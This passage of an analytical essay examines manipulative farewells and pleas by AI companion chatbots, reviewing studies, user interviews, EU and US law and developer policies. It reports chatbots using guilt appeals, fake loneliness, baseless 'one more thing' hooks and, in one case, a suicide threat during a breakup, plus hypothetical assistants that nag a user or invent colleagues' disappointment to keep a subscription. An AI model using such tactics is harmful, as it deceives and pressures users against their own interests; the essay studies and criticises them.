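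The finding on enjoyment held up in a second experiment, which compared the hook with a friendly farewell among 1,160 people chosen to represent the American population. The hook worked equally well after 5 minutes of chat and after 15. It raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale but left expected enjoyment at about 57. So the hook didn't keep people chatting by making them expect to enjoy it more. But the researchers didn't ask whether people enjoyed the extra minutes, and some may have.

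The evidence on curiosity is somewhat inconsistent. In the second experiment, the curiosity ratings accounted for only 6 or 7 seconds of extra chat, whereas the hook had added 82 seconds in the first. Yet in the coded conversations, everyone who wrote back after the hook showed curiosity, often by asking what the chatbot wanted to say. People were plainly curious, so the ratings probably measured curiosity poorly.

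The evidence that anger made people stay is weaker. Participants rated their anger only after they had finished chatting, and in at least one conversation the chatbot kept pleading after its first reply. People who stayed longer may have had more to be angry about, so their anger could be partly a result of staying. More than half of those who answered the guilt appeal did so politely, and only about a fifth were hostile. Participants weren't asked to rate politeness, so the statistical test couldn't show its effect.

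The people who stayed to argue seem to have reasoned well enough. One wrote "You can't stop me", and another told Jessie that it was about to stop existing. They had understood the plea and rejected it, and they lost only the time it took to type a reply.

Those who stayed to be polite are harder to judge. One reassured the chatbot, "You have been more than enough", and another suggested talking again after eight. Some of them probably replied out of habit, with hardly any deliberation, as Omar does when he gives his $5. This is a good habit among people, because it's usually wrong to ignore someone who seems upset. If Jessie feels nothing, the habit was misapplied but did little harm. Others may have deliberated and decided to type a kind sentence because closing the window without one would feel rude. The plea made leaving slightly unpleasant for them, and they dealt with that sensibly.

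Someone who stayed to end her discomfort might be akratic if she thought she should leave even after taking the discomfort into account. The experiment found little evidence of such people, since guilt explained none of the effect and closing the window would end the discomfort sooner than chatting would. But the experiment was unlikely to detect them. The researchers told participants when to say goodbye, so many hadn't themselves decided to leave. And few people feel they owe much to a chatbot they met 15 minutes ago, which is why De Freitas and colleagues had doubted that guilt would matter.

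The curiosity hook offers the user something for staying and attaches no penalty to leaving, so it isn't really pressure. Whether it is trickery depends on whether the chatbot has anything to offer. The researchers had chosen Jessie's line in advance, so Jessie had no "one more thing" to say. A participant who replied "Sure what is it?" was reasoning sensibly from a false belief. The same line would have been courteous if the chatbot had been about to remind her of an appointment.

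*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a talk abstract (De Freitas, 2026), adds that curiosity does less to keep people chatting when they perceive an intention to manipulate them. That is another reason to group the hook with trickery, since a trick tends to stop working once the target sees through it, whereas Tonya can see exactly what Irving is doing and still dread his sulk.

### After months together

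Many users have a much closer relationship with a chatbot than Jessie's partners did. Harvard's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports an earlier finding by De Freitas that about half of Replika's users have a romantic relationship with their companion. Guilt may matter much more to these users.

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had or used to have an AI partner, and 13 of them shared parts of their chats. One woman had decided to delete Replika after an exam because she no longer needed its support, but the farewell conversation made her "second-guess everything". It may have reminded her of something she valued, or it may have unsettled a sound decision. As with the father who warms to the phone on the fifth evening, it would help to know whether her doubts would have lasted through a week away from the app.

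Another woman told her companion every morning that she loved him, and he kept asking whether she really did, however often she swore it. This is very close to nagging, except that no answer would satisfy him. A third woman's AI boyfriend would get angry and block her, and she had to win him back. The quarrels also cost her money, because they quickly used up her free messages and she had to buy more from the company.

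In the most extreme case, a companion chatbot threatened suicide during a breakup. The user didn't think that a real person would die, but the threat still scared her, because suicide isn't "a light topic to talk about". The relationship ended anyway, and she told the researchers that she was afraid to try another one with an AI. Like the robbery victim who keeps his wallet, she can complain about the threat even though it failed.

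Chen and Hiniker conclude that companies design companions to hold on to users. That may be true, but chats and interviews can't establish it. The companion that threatened suicide, for example, was a character a user had created, based on a mentally ill man in a book. De Freitas and colleagues also leave open whether manipulative farewells come from developers' instructions, from training, or from some unplanned side effect. The effect on the user can be the same in each case, but whether a system without intentions can manipulate anyone is a separate question.

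Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had judged likely to come from teenagers. They found that knowing a companion was artificial didn't prevent guilt, obligation or grief. They had searched for posts about attachment and distress, so their results can't show how common these feelings are. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) suggests that the guilt arises partly because a companion never gets tired or has to be up early, which leaves the user solely responsible for ending every conversation.

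Regular use doesn't have to create such a tie. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with a companion or played word games every day for three weeks. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming. But people assigned to chat with a companion may not resemble people who choose an AI partner.

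### Whether the chatbot is lonely

If Priya's chatbot feels nothing, its claim that it will be lonely is false. If she believes the claim and stays because it makes her feel guilty, the plea is trickery as well as pressure.

But she may not believe it. Michal Luria, who studies people's relationships with computers, says in Karpas (2026), *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that nearly all users know they are talking to a chatbot. Users who know this may still think it has feelings. According to *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), some adults believe that some AI systems are already sentient, and Replika users express real care for their companion's supposed wellbeing.

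Priya could also feel guilty even if she were sure that the chatbot feels nothing. Karpas compares companion chatbots to the Tamagotchi, a 1996 toy with a digital creature that died if its owner neglected it. Owners knew it wasn't sentient, but many became very attached to it. Priya would likewise have no false belief, but her guilt still wouldn't be fitting, because she would be hurting nobody. On Noggle's early account, a plea intended to produce such guilt would be manipulative even though it deceived no one.

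The plea differs from a sad film because it uses a fictional loneliness to change what Priya does with her evening, while a film doesn't ask its audience to do anything for the characters. People cry at films knowing that nobody has died, and we don't usually say that the director tricked them. Critics do call some films manipulative, but they generally mean something worse than that the film was sad.

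If the system can be lonely, the plea may be true. Her guilt could then be partly fitting, and she would have to take the chatbot into account, as Sam does Ellen. She would still be entitled to go to bed, but she might have a new complaint against the company, which would have created something that suffers whenever a customer logs off. Nora did something similar on a small scale when she raised the children's hopes and left Paul to disappoint them.

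| | The system can be lonely | The system feels nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Priya thinks it will be lonely | The plea is pressure, and her guilt may be partly fitting | The plea is pressure and trickery, because her guilt rests on a false belief |
| Priya thinks it feels nothing | She may overlook a real cost of leaving | She has no false belief about it, but any guilt she feels is not fitting |

The plea itself does little to help her decide which column she is in. The researchers had fixed the words of Jessie's guilt appeal, so it would have appeared whatever was going on inside the model. The apps in the audit ranged from no manipulative replies to 59%, and this more likely reflects different choices by the companies than greater loneliness in PolyBuzz's characters. A plea that comes regardless of the facts is not evidence of them, and the same is true of Ellen's sigh if she sighs every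 time Sam goes away. But the plea isn't evidence that the system feels nothing, either.

Other things that companions claim about themselves are easier to check. Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, propose comparing a chatbot's self-descriptions with its records and its users' judgements, then classing each claim as supported, contradicted or unresolved. They tried this on Lita, a companion they had built and tested on nine colleagues for about a month. Lita said that its conversations were changing it, but the software meant to build up those changes had never worked. Only one of the nine users agreed with the claim. The users were worse at spotting a fault in Lita's memory. The software had discarded 73.6% of its observations about them, but their average rating of how well Lita understood their interests was middling.

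The same method could test some pleas. If Priya's companion tells her "I thought about you all day", but the program runs only when she writes to it, the records contradict the claim. They would also be evidence that it wasn't lonely while she was at work, at least in the ordinary sense. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants thought that her companion's sense of time depended almost entirely on their conversations, and inferred that he might be especially afraid of being ignored. But if she was right about his sense of time, he might not notice her absence. The records probably couldn't settle a claim like "I'm sad that you're going", because it is about the moment when the system produces the reply.

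### Whom users blame

De Freitas and colleagues also asked whether such tactics would turn people against the company. In their last experiment, 1,137 Americans imagined using an app from an invented company. Each read one goodbye and the reply to it, and rated their reactions on 100-point scales.

| | Neutral reply | Curiosity hook | Guilt appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would consider quitting the app | 46 | 43 | 70 |
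| Would criticise it to others | 35 | 36 | 62 |
| Company is liable | 58 | 64 | 76 |
| Company deserves to be sued | 17 | 17 | 31 |

The guilt appeal did significantly worse than the neutral reply on every measure, and physical restraint did slightly worse still. The hook didn't differ significantly from the neutral reply on any of them. We can't infer from these ratings how many people would quit, since it's easy to say you would quit an app you have only imagined using. The liability scores are also strange, because it's hard to see what the company would be liable for in the neutral reply, which was just "Okay. That's all for now". The differences between replies are probably more informative than the scores themselves.

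De Freitas exaggerates slightly in telling Karpas that people are bad at detecting manipulation by a curiosity hook. Participants in this experiment did rate the hook as more manipulative than the neutral reply, but they didn't hold it against the company. Perhaps people mind pressure more than a minor trick, because a guilt appeal feels unpleasant and a hook only wastes a little of their time.

In the first experiment, the hook produced nearly four times as many messages as the guilt appeal, so a company that looked only at usage and complaints would drop the pleas and keep the hooks. Companies may also lose business by making chatbots polite. *Polite But Boring?* (2026), a study of how chatbots give feedback, found that a polite style made people less angry and guilty than a more provocative one, but also engaged them less. Flourish, however, used no pleas or hooks in any of its 200 goodbyes.

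## What law and company rules say about pressure the user can see

Suppose Priya decides to stop paying for her companion app. When she starts to cancel, the chatbot writes, "I'll be so sad if you cancel." She thinks about it for a minute and keeps the subscription for another month. She is an adult, she can read the whole message, and she knows she can still cancel.

Several laws and company policies now restrict manipulation by chatbots. A rule against hidden influence can't cover this message, because Priya saw it. A rule against impairing people's reasoning covers it only if the message made her decide badly. But a rule against a particular means of influence, such as pretending to be upset, can cover it even if she reasoned well.

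### The European ban on manipulative AI

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques, but only if they meet several conditions. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision. It must lead her to a decision she would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A practice has to meet all these conditions, according to the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, published in February 2025. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission thinks authorities should read the ban narrowly because the fines are so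 high.

Priya's message could be purposefully manipulative, though it is not subliminal. The Commission calls techniques purposefully manipulative if they are designed to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy, or objectively aim to. They typically exploit biases or psychological vulnerabilities. A technique can qualify even if nobody intended it to manipulate, because a chatbot can learn manipulative techniques from its training data. This matters for companion apps because the study of their farewells did not establish whether anyone had designed the pleading.

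The ban also covers some influence that people notice. Recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, mentions techniques that people are aware of but cannot control or resist. So the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* is too narrow when it describes the Article as targeting AI that subtly manipulates people without their noticing.

However, the recital helps only people who can't resist. Priya could have cancelled, so it doesn't obviously help her. It fits the father only if his teenager's nagging was so relentless that he couldn't resist. It is unclear what the recital implies about someone who could resist but gives in against her own judgement, and a regulator would struggle to tell her apart from someone who couldn't.

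The guidelines are also somewhat inconsistent about open influence. They describe manipulation as covert "in most cases" and contrast it with persuasion, where people know about the attempt to influence them and can choose freely. Priya's case might fit that description of persuasion, but under the guidelines persuasion should also give people accurate information. If the chatbot feels nothing, it has told her something false, and the message might be a deceptive technique. Labelling the chatbot as an AI might not correct the false impression, because Priya could know that it is software and still believe that software can be sad.

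### An informed decision and a significant harm

The Article covers a manipulative technique only if it appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision. The European Commission explains that people need to know their options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the AI system might affect their behaviour. Priya knows what the app costs and what she gets for it. She may not know how strongly a plea will affect her, just as most people who imagined being asked for their unlocked phones wrongly thought they would refuse. A lawyer could argue that she therefore lacked information the Commission says she needs, but she already lacked it before the message arrived, and the Article requires the technique itself to impair her ability to decide.

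The condition is harder to meet if Noggle is right that pressure works through akrasia. If Priya concludes that she should cancel and then doesn't, she has made an informed decision and failed to act on it. The Article's wording doesn't fit that failure well, although the Commission also refers to hindering "free choice", and a regulator could stretch that phrase to cover it.

The requirement of significant harm is the clearest obstacle. If the extra month costs Priya €10, a million customers like her would together lose €10 million. The Commission treats the number of people affected as relevant, but also says the effects on individuals must be significant in each case. So a regulator can't reach the threshold just by adding up small losses. Short-lived, reversible effects also count for less unless they happen often.

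The Commission's guidelines describe two companion apps. One uses emotional cues to make its users dependent, which encourages addiction-like behaviour and could lead to suicidal behaviour. This is an example of psychological harm that the ban could cover. The other app has a humanlike design that makes people use it more, but it falls outside the ban because it isn't otherwise manipulative in a way likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment. An app that sends every departing customer a plea to stay seems to lie somewhere between them.

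Article 5(1)(b) deals separately with AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires significant harm, but it doesn't require the AI to impair anyone's ability to make an informed decision because, the Commission explains, these vulnerabilities already reduce that ability. One of the Commission's examples is a system that simulates emotional responses to children, fostering unhealthy attachment and manipulating how long they keep using it. Article 5(1)(b) doesn't cover exploiting an adult's loneliness, because the Commission doesn't count loneliness as a social or economic situation, but doing so could still violate Article 5(1)(a).

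The EU amended the Act in July 2026. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), the amendment added two prohibitions to Article 5, which also bans manipulation. The new prohibitions take effect on 2 December 2026.

### A salesman who might lose his job

European consumer law comes closer to covering open pressure. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans "aggressive" practices as well as misleading ones. A practice is aggressive if harassment, coercion or undue influence significantly impairs the average consumer's freedom of choice, or is likely to, and so leads her to a decision she wouldn't otherwise have made. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power over a consumer to pressure her in a way that significantly limits her ability to make an informed decision. It requires neither force nor deception. Courts also consider the timing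 and persistence of the pressure, and whether the trader makes it disproportionately hard to end a contract.

The directive also lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances. One is explicitly telling a consumer that the trader's job or livelihood will be in jeopardy if she doesn't buy.

Suppose a man selling windows tells Ruth at her door, "If you don't sign tonight, I'll lose my job," and this is true. Ruth knows what he wants and why he is telling her. A kind person might reasonably take his job into account, and Ruth might even judge correctly that she would rather pay for new windows than feel responsible for his dismissal. The directive still bans his remark, and a court doesn't have to find that she reasoned badly or that the remark affected her decision.

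The rule therefore bans guilt pressure whether or not the salesman has bypassed Ruth's reason. One explanation is that Ruth is deciding whether she wants windows, and the salesman has no right to make her responsible for his livelihood as well. The doctor likewise had no right to make his goodwill depend on his patient's taking the drug. This explains the ban better than a concern about lies does. Most customers can't check whether a salesman is about to lose his job, but the directive already bans misleading claims, so a lawmaker worried only about lies wouldn't have needed a separate ban that also covers true ones.

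The ban is narrow, though, and Ellen would have no trouble complying with it. It applies only when the salesman is explicit, so he could still sigh and say that it has been a terrible month.

The general test for aggressive practices can still cover less explicit appeals. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice considered how the Polish telecoms company Orange Polska had customers sign contracts in front of the courier who delivered them. The court held that this wasn't aggressive in itself but could become so if the courier pressured the customer, for example by telling her that he might get a poor assessment from his employer if she didn't sign. That remark could also be true, and the customer would notice it and could weigh it.

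Priya's message isn't on the list of practices that are always unfair, because it doesn't mention anyone's job. Whether it is aggressive depends largely on whether the company exploited a position of power. A user who has confided in a companion every night for a year may feel that the company can take away someone she loves, while someone who downloaded the app last week is more like any other customer reading a sentimental advertisement. A court would also have to find that the plea significantly impaired the average consumer's freedom of choice, which is probably not true of one mild sentence followed by a working cancel button.

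But the European Commission notes that consumer law doesn't require serious harm, only a likely effect on the average consumer's decision. The average consumer is reasonably well informed and observant, but the Court of Justice accepted in 2024 that cognitive biases may impair their decisions. So a company can't defend a series of pleas just by saying that a perfectly rational customer would have ignored them.

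### American laws on companion chatbots

American states have mostly written new laws for chatbots. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists the main duties under California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026. Companies must disclose that the chatbot isn't human, have a plan for users in a mental health crisis, and give minors extra protection, such as regular breaks. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) notes that SB 243 lacks those two states' stronger bans on manipulative engagement techniques. Under that law, a chatbot can therefore tell Priya how sad it will be, as long as the company has made clear that she is talking to a chatbot.

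Washington's HB 2225 is much closer to a ban on the message itself. It requires operators to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that cause a chatbot to "engage in or prolong an emotional relationship with the user" (quoted in Mayer Brown, 2026). BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, mentions simulating distress as one example, and IAPP's *A View from DC* quotes another, soliciting purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship". The message to Priya simulates distress and suggests that she should keep paying for the chatbot's sake.

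The provision in the Washington State Legislature's *ESHB 2225* doesn't require anyone to show that a plea fooled the user, impaired her reasoning or did her serious harm. But it applies only if the operator knows that the user is a minor or the chatbot is directed at minors, so it would protect a fifteen-year-old from the plea but not Priya.

The word "simulating" also implies that the chatbot isn't really distressed. The legislators probably believed this, but a company could argue that its system was expressing a feeling, not simulating one. That would be an odd defence, because the company would be admitting that its system suffers when customers leave. A ban on expressing distress to keep a user, whether or not the distress was real, would avoid the argument. The European rule similarly applies whether or not the salesman's job is in danger.

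The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart* (2026) describes Washington's law as the most prescriptive of the three. All three laws let individuals sue, but Oregon's and Washington's take effect on 1 January 2027. Oregon's SB 1546 defines companion chatbots more narrowly and has more exceptions. Morgan Lewis groups Oregon's restrictions on manipulation with Washington's, but Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots* classifies the Oregon law as protecting minors only from "extreme harms".

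Public Citizen's list, last updated on 23 June 2026, includes 13 enacted measures, nine of them in the extreme-harms category. It describes only Washington's as protecting minors from manipulative features without qualification, while Georgia's covers "some" of them. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports wider protection, with most of the new laws requiring reasonable measures against emotional dependency and manipulation of minors, and against chatbots' claims to be human or sentient. "I'll be so sad" comes close to a claim of sentience, so a state could restrict it on that ground without deciding whether it is manipulative.

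Tennessee's SB 1493, as Public Citizen summarises it, makes it unlawful to train a chatbot to be manipulative. The offence is the training itself, so the law could apply even if every user ignored the chatbot's pleas, but it might miss pleading that nobody trained the system to do. The European ban can cover such unplanned manipulation, but it requires likely harm and either an effect on behaviour or the aim of one.

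California went further in September 2026 with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide after using ChatGPT. Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026) reports that companies must act to stop chatbots from encouraging children to rely on them for emotional support. By default, chatbots must also limit children to an hour of continuous use and two hours a day, though parents can change these settings. The time limits apply even if a chatbot urges a child to stay, so nobody has to judge its messages to enforce them.

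The law may also protect some adults by accident. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, explain that operators must either determine every user's age or apply the protections for minors to everyone. If Priya lives in California and her app doesn't check ages, she would get the same protections as a child.

Limiting these rules to minors makes some sense. Many adults choose a companion because they want an emotional relationship, and a ban on prolonging such relationships would come close to banning the product. Legislators can also presume, without proof in each case, that children are less able to resist pressure. But the argument for protecting adults from guilt pressure doesn't depend on their being unable to resist it, as the rule about the salesman's job shows. Virginia's bill SB 796 aims to curb emotional dependence among users of all ages, but Public Citizen reports that the state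 has carried it over to 2027.

### What the developers promise

Companies can set stricter rules for their own systems than the law does. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, includes a commitment not to let anyone use them for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. The commitment doesn't define manipulation. One sentence sent to one customer hardly seems scaled, but sending it to everyone who tried to cancel would be.

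The Model Spec has also barred the assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, and has listed psychological manipulation as one way of doing so. This rule works well for an assistant with a hidden aim, but less well for a companion that pleads because its maker wants to keep subscribers, since the agenda is then the company's.

A section called "Respect real-world ties" fits Priya's message better. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added it in October 2025 to discourage language or behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. It applies even if the user sees the assistant as a kind of companion. It is a root-level rule, so neither users nor other companies building on OpenAI's models can override it with instructions. An update in August 2026 clarified how the assistant should relate to teenagers.

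This section of OpenAI's Model Spec concerns what a message encourages, even if the influence is open and the reasoning is sound. If an assistant tells a user it will be sad without her, that plausibly encourages her to feel responsible for it and to stay attached. But the rule describes intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its models didn't yet fully follow the Model Spec.

In March 2026, OpenAI also updated one of its models to use less "teaser-style phrasing", such as "You'll never believe…", which is closer to the curiosity hook. The company presented this as an improvement in tone and didn't mention manipulation. Still, the update shows that a developer can reduce a way of keeping people in a conversation without first deciding whether it bypasses their reason.

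Google DeepMind's published work relies more on what happens to the target's thinking. In a 2024 paper on persuasive AI, Seliem El-Sayed and colleagues there distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation, which exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade people's decision-making. By that definition, the message is manipulative if it misrepresents the chatbot's feelings and this leads Priya to make a worse decision. If she knows the sadness is fake and stays to avoid an awkward moment, it is much harder to say that anything has degraded her decision.

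Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out when a model's abilities call for extra precautions, has also covered harmful manipulation since September 2025. This part covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm on a large scale. Pressuring a user to buy a month's subscription to a companion app falls far below that threshold.

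### The same message under each rule

The table applies each rule to "I'll be so sad if you cancel", sent once to Priya and once to a fifteen-year-old. It assumes the operator knows both users' ages, each law applies where the user lives, and each company rule applies to the model behind the app. The Oregon and Washington laws are not yet in force.

| Rule | What it mainly depends on | Does it cover Priya's message? | And the fifteen-year-old's? |
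|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Impaired decision and significant harm | Almost certainly not | Only if serious harm is likely |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Exploited vulnerability and significant harm | No | Only if serious harm is likely |
| EU ban on aggressive practices | Pressure that significantly impairs free choice | Probably not, unless the pleading persists or she is very attached | More likely |
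| EU ban on citing the trader's job or livelihood | Means used | No | No |
| California SB 243 | Disclosure and safety measures | No | No |
| Washington HB 2225 | Means used | No | Yes |
| Oregon SB 1546 | Means used | No | Probably |
| Tennessee SB 1493 | How the developer trained the chatbot | Only if it was trained to manipulate | Only if it was trained to manipulate |
| California SB 1119 (Adam's Law) | Encouraging emotional reliance | Only if the app treats everyone as a minor | Probably |
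| OpenAI's "Respect real-world ties" | Encouraging emotional reliance | Probably | Probably |
| Google DeepMind's 2024 definition | Means used and worse decision-making | Only if it makes her decide worse | Only if it makes the teenager decide worse |
| Google DeepMind's safety framework | Severe harm on a large scale | No | No |

None of the laws clearly protects Priya from a single plea. Under the rules that depend on her reasoning, she would have to show that something went wrong in a decision that may have been quite sensible, which is the same difficulty philosophers have with Tonya. The rules that name a specific method avoid this difficulty, but the laws that name simulated distress protect only minors.

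A rule that names a specific technique is also easier to evade. If the company replaced the plea with "Are you sure? Most people who leave come back within a week", the chatbot would no longer be simulating distress, but the message would still put pressure on Priya to stay. Washington's general phrase about prolonging an emotional relationship might cover the new message, but a court would have to decide whether the technique was "manipulative". By contrast, "You'll lose your saved conversations if you cancel" might keep just as many customers, but it is a fair warning if it is true and the company has no practical way to preserve the conversations. If the company deletes them only to discourage people from leaving, Priya has reason to complain even though the message is accurate.

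## Judging whether an AI assistant presses too hard

An assistant that nobody treats as a companion can also put pressure on people, and sometimes it should. A rule against all pressure would stop an assistant from telling a man to call an ambulance, so someone has to judge which pressure is acceptable. Five questions help. Is the downside of refusing real, or did someone create it? Does the emotion fit the situation? Does repetition add a reason, or only wear the user out? Can the user easily end the pressure? Would the assistant use the same tactic whether or not it showed the user a reason?

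### Four short exchanges

Victor, who is sixty-one, tells an assistant that he has had a tight pain across his chest for half an hour, and asks which antacid works fastest. The assistant replies that this could be a heart attack and that he should call an ambulance now. Victor says it's only the curry he had for dinner. The assistant answers that a heart attack can feel like indigestion, and again tells him to call an ambulance. When he asks about antacids again, it points out that the pain has now lasted forty minutes and repeats its advice.

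The danger to Victor doesn't depend on anything the assistant says, and fear is a fitting response to it. The second warning addresses the curry, and the third adds that the pain isn't passing. He can close the app, and he would presumably have got a different answer if he had described a bruise from a football. So the assistant isn't pressing too hard. Judges might differ if Victor said that he was dying of cancer and had decided against any more hospitals, because he would then be refusing with knowledge of the facts. They might also differ if the assistant refused to discuss anything else until he called, because that would be a penalty the assistant had created, though a well-meant one.

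Grace has decided to leave a secure accounting job to train as a nurse. She has told her AI assistant about her savings and the pension she will lose, and she asks it for a resignation letter. It suggests waiting until she has a written offer of a training place, and she says she already has one. It then writes the letter but adds that many people regret leaving secure jobs, and it repeats the remark with each of the next three drafts.

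From the second draft on, the assistant presses Grace slightly too hard. The risk to her income is real, some anxiety about it is fitting, and the point about the written offer was worth making once. But she had already weighed the risk of regret, and by the fourth draft the remark can only make her doubt herself or tire of asking. She can avoid it by writing the letter herself, but then she loses the help she came for. The assistant repeats the remark whatever she says, which suggests that it would do so whether or not the remark was informative.

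Not everyone would call this manipulative, since, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone can argue to excess without manipulating anyone. Judges could also reasonably allow one last reminder before Grace sends the letter, because she can't easily take it back. A new fact, such as a bonus due next month, would justify speaking up at any point.

Ben manages a design team and is about to let its subscription to an assistant lapse. The assistant writes, "Your colleagues will be let down if you do this." Nobody but Ben has used the assistant since the summer, and every departing customer gets the same sentence. His colleagues won't notice the change, so he has no reason to feel guilty about it. Although the assistant says this only once and Ben can click past it in a second, it still presses too hard, because it uses his loyalty to his colleagues to sell him a renewal, with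 no regard for whether they would mind.

The verdict would change if three of his colleagues had edited files there that week. The assistant should then tell him, and "let down" would be a slightly sentimental way to describe a real inconvenience. Judges would disagree more about a true warning of a loss that the company itself creates, such as when it deletes files only to discourage cancellations.

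Suppose Anna asks an assistant to shorten a message telling her friend Kasia that she won't be at Kasia's birthday party because she "can't face another of those evenings". The assistant shortens it, correctly warns Anna that the phrase will hurt Kasia, and offers a version without it. Anna keeps the phrase anyway, and the assistant drops the subject.

The warning doesn't put too much pressure on Anna, even if it makes her feel bad. She hears it once, can ignore it without penalty, and wouldn't have received it if the phrase were harmless. Kasia's feelings are real, and a little guilt about hurting them is appropriate. Some judges would object that Anna had asked for a shorter message, not for moral advice, and that a friend may comment on such things more freely than software may. Others would think that an assistant had failed her if it said nothing about the phrase.

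| | Victor's chest pain | Grace's resignation | Ben's subscription | Anna's message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the cost real or created? | Real | Real | Neither, since it is imaginary | Real |
| Is the emotion fitting? | Yes | At first | No | Yes |
| Does repetition add a reason? | Yes | No | No repetition | No repetition |
| Is there a cheap way out? | Yes | Only by giving up the help | Yes | Yes |
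| Same tactic without a reason? | No | Apparently | Yes | No |
| Too much pressure? | No | Yes, mildly | Yes | No |

### Two simpler tests

The question about using the same tactic without a reason leads to the right verdict in all four cases, while two more familiar tests do much worse.

One test is to object only to hidden influence. All four users can read what the assistant writes and tell what it wants them to do, so every exchange passes, including Ben's. A defender of the test could reply that Ben doesn't know that everybody gets the sentence about colleagues. But even if the company printed that fact underneath, the sentence would still play on his loyalty.

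Klenk repeats a harsher example of Gorin's, in which a man competing with a recovering alcoholic for a promotion keeps offering her drinks and describing the pleasures of being drunk, and makes no secret of why. She relapses and he gets the promotion. Klenk also points out that if manipulation must by definition be hidden, it stops being manipulation whenever the target sees through it. Whether a company manipulates people would then depend partly on how alert its customers are, and the obvious remedy would be to educate the customers and leave the company alone.

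Some AI researchers count influence as manipulation only if it is hidden. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which tests an interface that reveals a system's tactics to its users, defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards a hidden objective. That definition makes sense for an interface that works by disclosure, but it leaves out an assistant that nags users openly.

The other simple test is to forbid emotional appeals. This would stop the warnings to Victor and Anna, the two users whose assistants did nothing wrong. It would also rule out much ordinary moral persuasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of appealing to the Golden Rule by asking people to imagine being on the receiving end of what they are about to do. Such an appeal might help Anna. Meanwhile, Grace's assistant could obey the ban and still add a dry statistic about regret to every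 draft in place of its remark.

### Caring whether people see a reason

Klenk bases his own account of manipulation on something close to the fifth question. On his view, someone acts manipulatively if he aims to get another person to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregards whether the method reveals to her any reasons she may have to do so. He can be manipulating her even if he knows that she has excellent reasons, because the account depends on whether he chose the method to help her see them. Under the test Klenk draws from this in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, someone who is persuading rather than manipulating would have chosen a different method if this one hadn't revealed reasons.

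Klenk's example is the reminders a meditation app sends its users. The reminders are manipulative if the designers chose them to increase use of the app, whatever the users' reasons, but not if they chose them to show people why they might want to be mindful. The account easily covers pressure, since people usually sulk or plead because it works. It also explains what is manipulative about Ben's message without requiring that he reasoned badly or failed to notice anything. It doesn't rule out emotion, since Klenk accepts that a picture or a display of feeling can help someone recognise a reason.

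Marcia Baron similarly proposed in 2014 that manipulators combine an aim with recklessness about how they achieve it. But in law, a reckless person usually knows about a risk and ignores it, while a careless one may never have noticed it. A company that learns from its data that the line about colleagues mostly keeps anxious customers paying, and leaves it in, is reckless, while one that never looked at the data is only careless. If Baron means "reckless" in the legal sense, her description fits only the first company, but Klenk's fits both.

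The obvious objection is that these accounts count too much as manipulation. Klenk admits that sellers seldom aim to reveal buyers' reasons, so a great many economic exchanges count as manipulative. So does a parent's making a game of getting a toddler into her coat. Baron's version may apply to fewer people, but it would still apply to a salesman who wants his commission and doesn't much care how he gets it. Klenk replies that calling something "manipulative" needn't be a criticism. He thinks manipulation is often permissible and is wrong only where the situation calls for persuasion.

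That reply is consistent, but it makes the word "manipulation" much less useful. A customer who complains that an assistant manipulated her usually means that it did something wrong. On Klenk's account, she would still have to show that it did.

The account also gives an odd result if we change Victor's story. Suppose the company made its assistant insistent about chest pain only because its lawyers feared a lawsuit, and would have done so whether or not insistence helped anyone see a reason. On this account, Victor's warning would then be manipulative, even though it is true, frightens him no more than it should, and may save his life. Conversely, even if the developers of Grace's assistant sincerely wanted users to see the risks of resigning, the fourth reminder would be just as tiresome. So the fifth question can't replace the others, because it mostly concerns why someone chose the tactic,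 and Victor and Grace also care about what the tactic does to them.

### What is different about a machine

Repeating a request takes a person effort, so when the teenager asked for a phone every night, her father learned something about how much she wanted it. An assistant can add a remark to every draft without effort, so Grace learns nothing from the fourth repetition about how serious the risk is. But tirelessness also has advantages, because an assistant can explain to Victor for the tenth time why he should call, when a tired nurse might have snapped at him by then.

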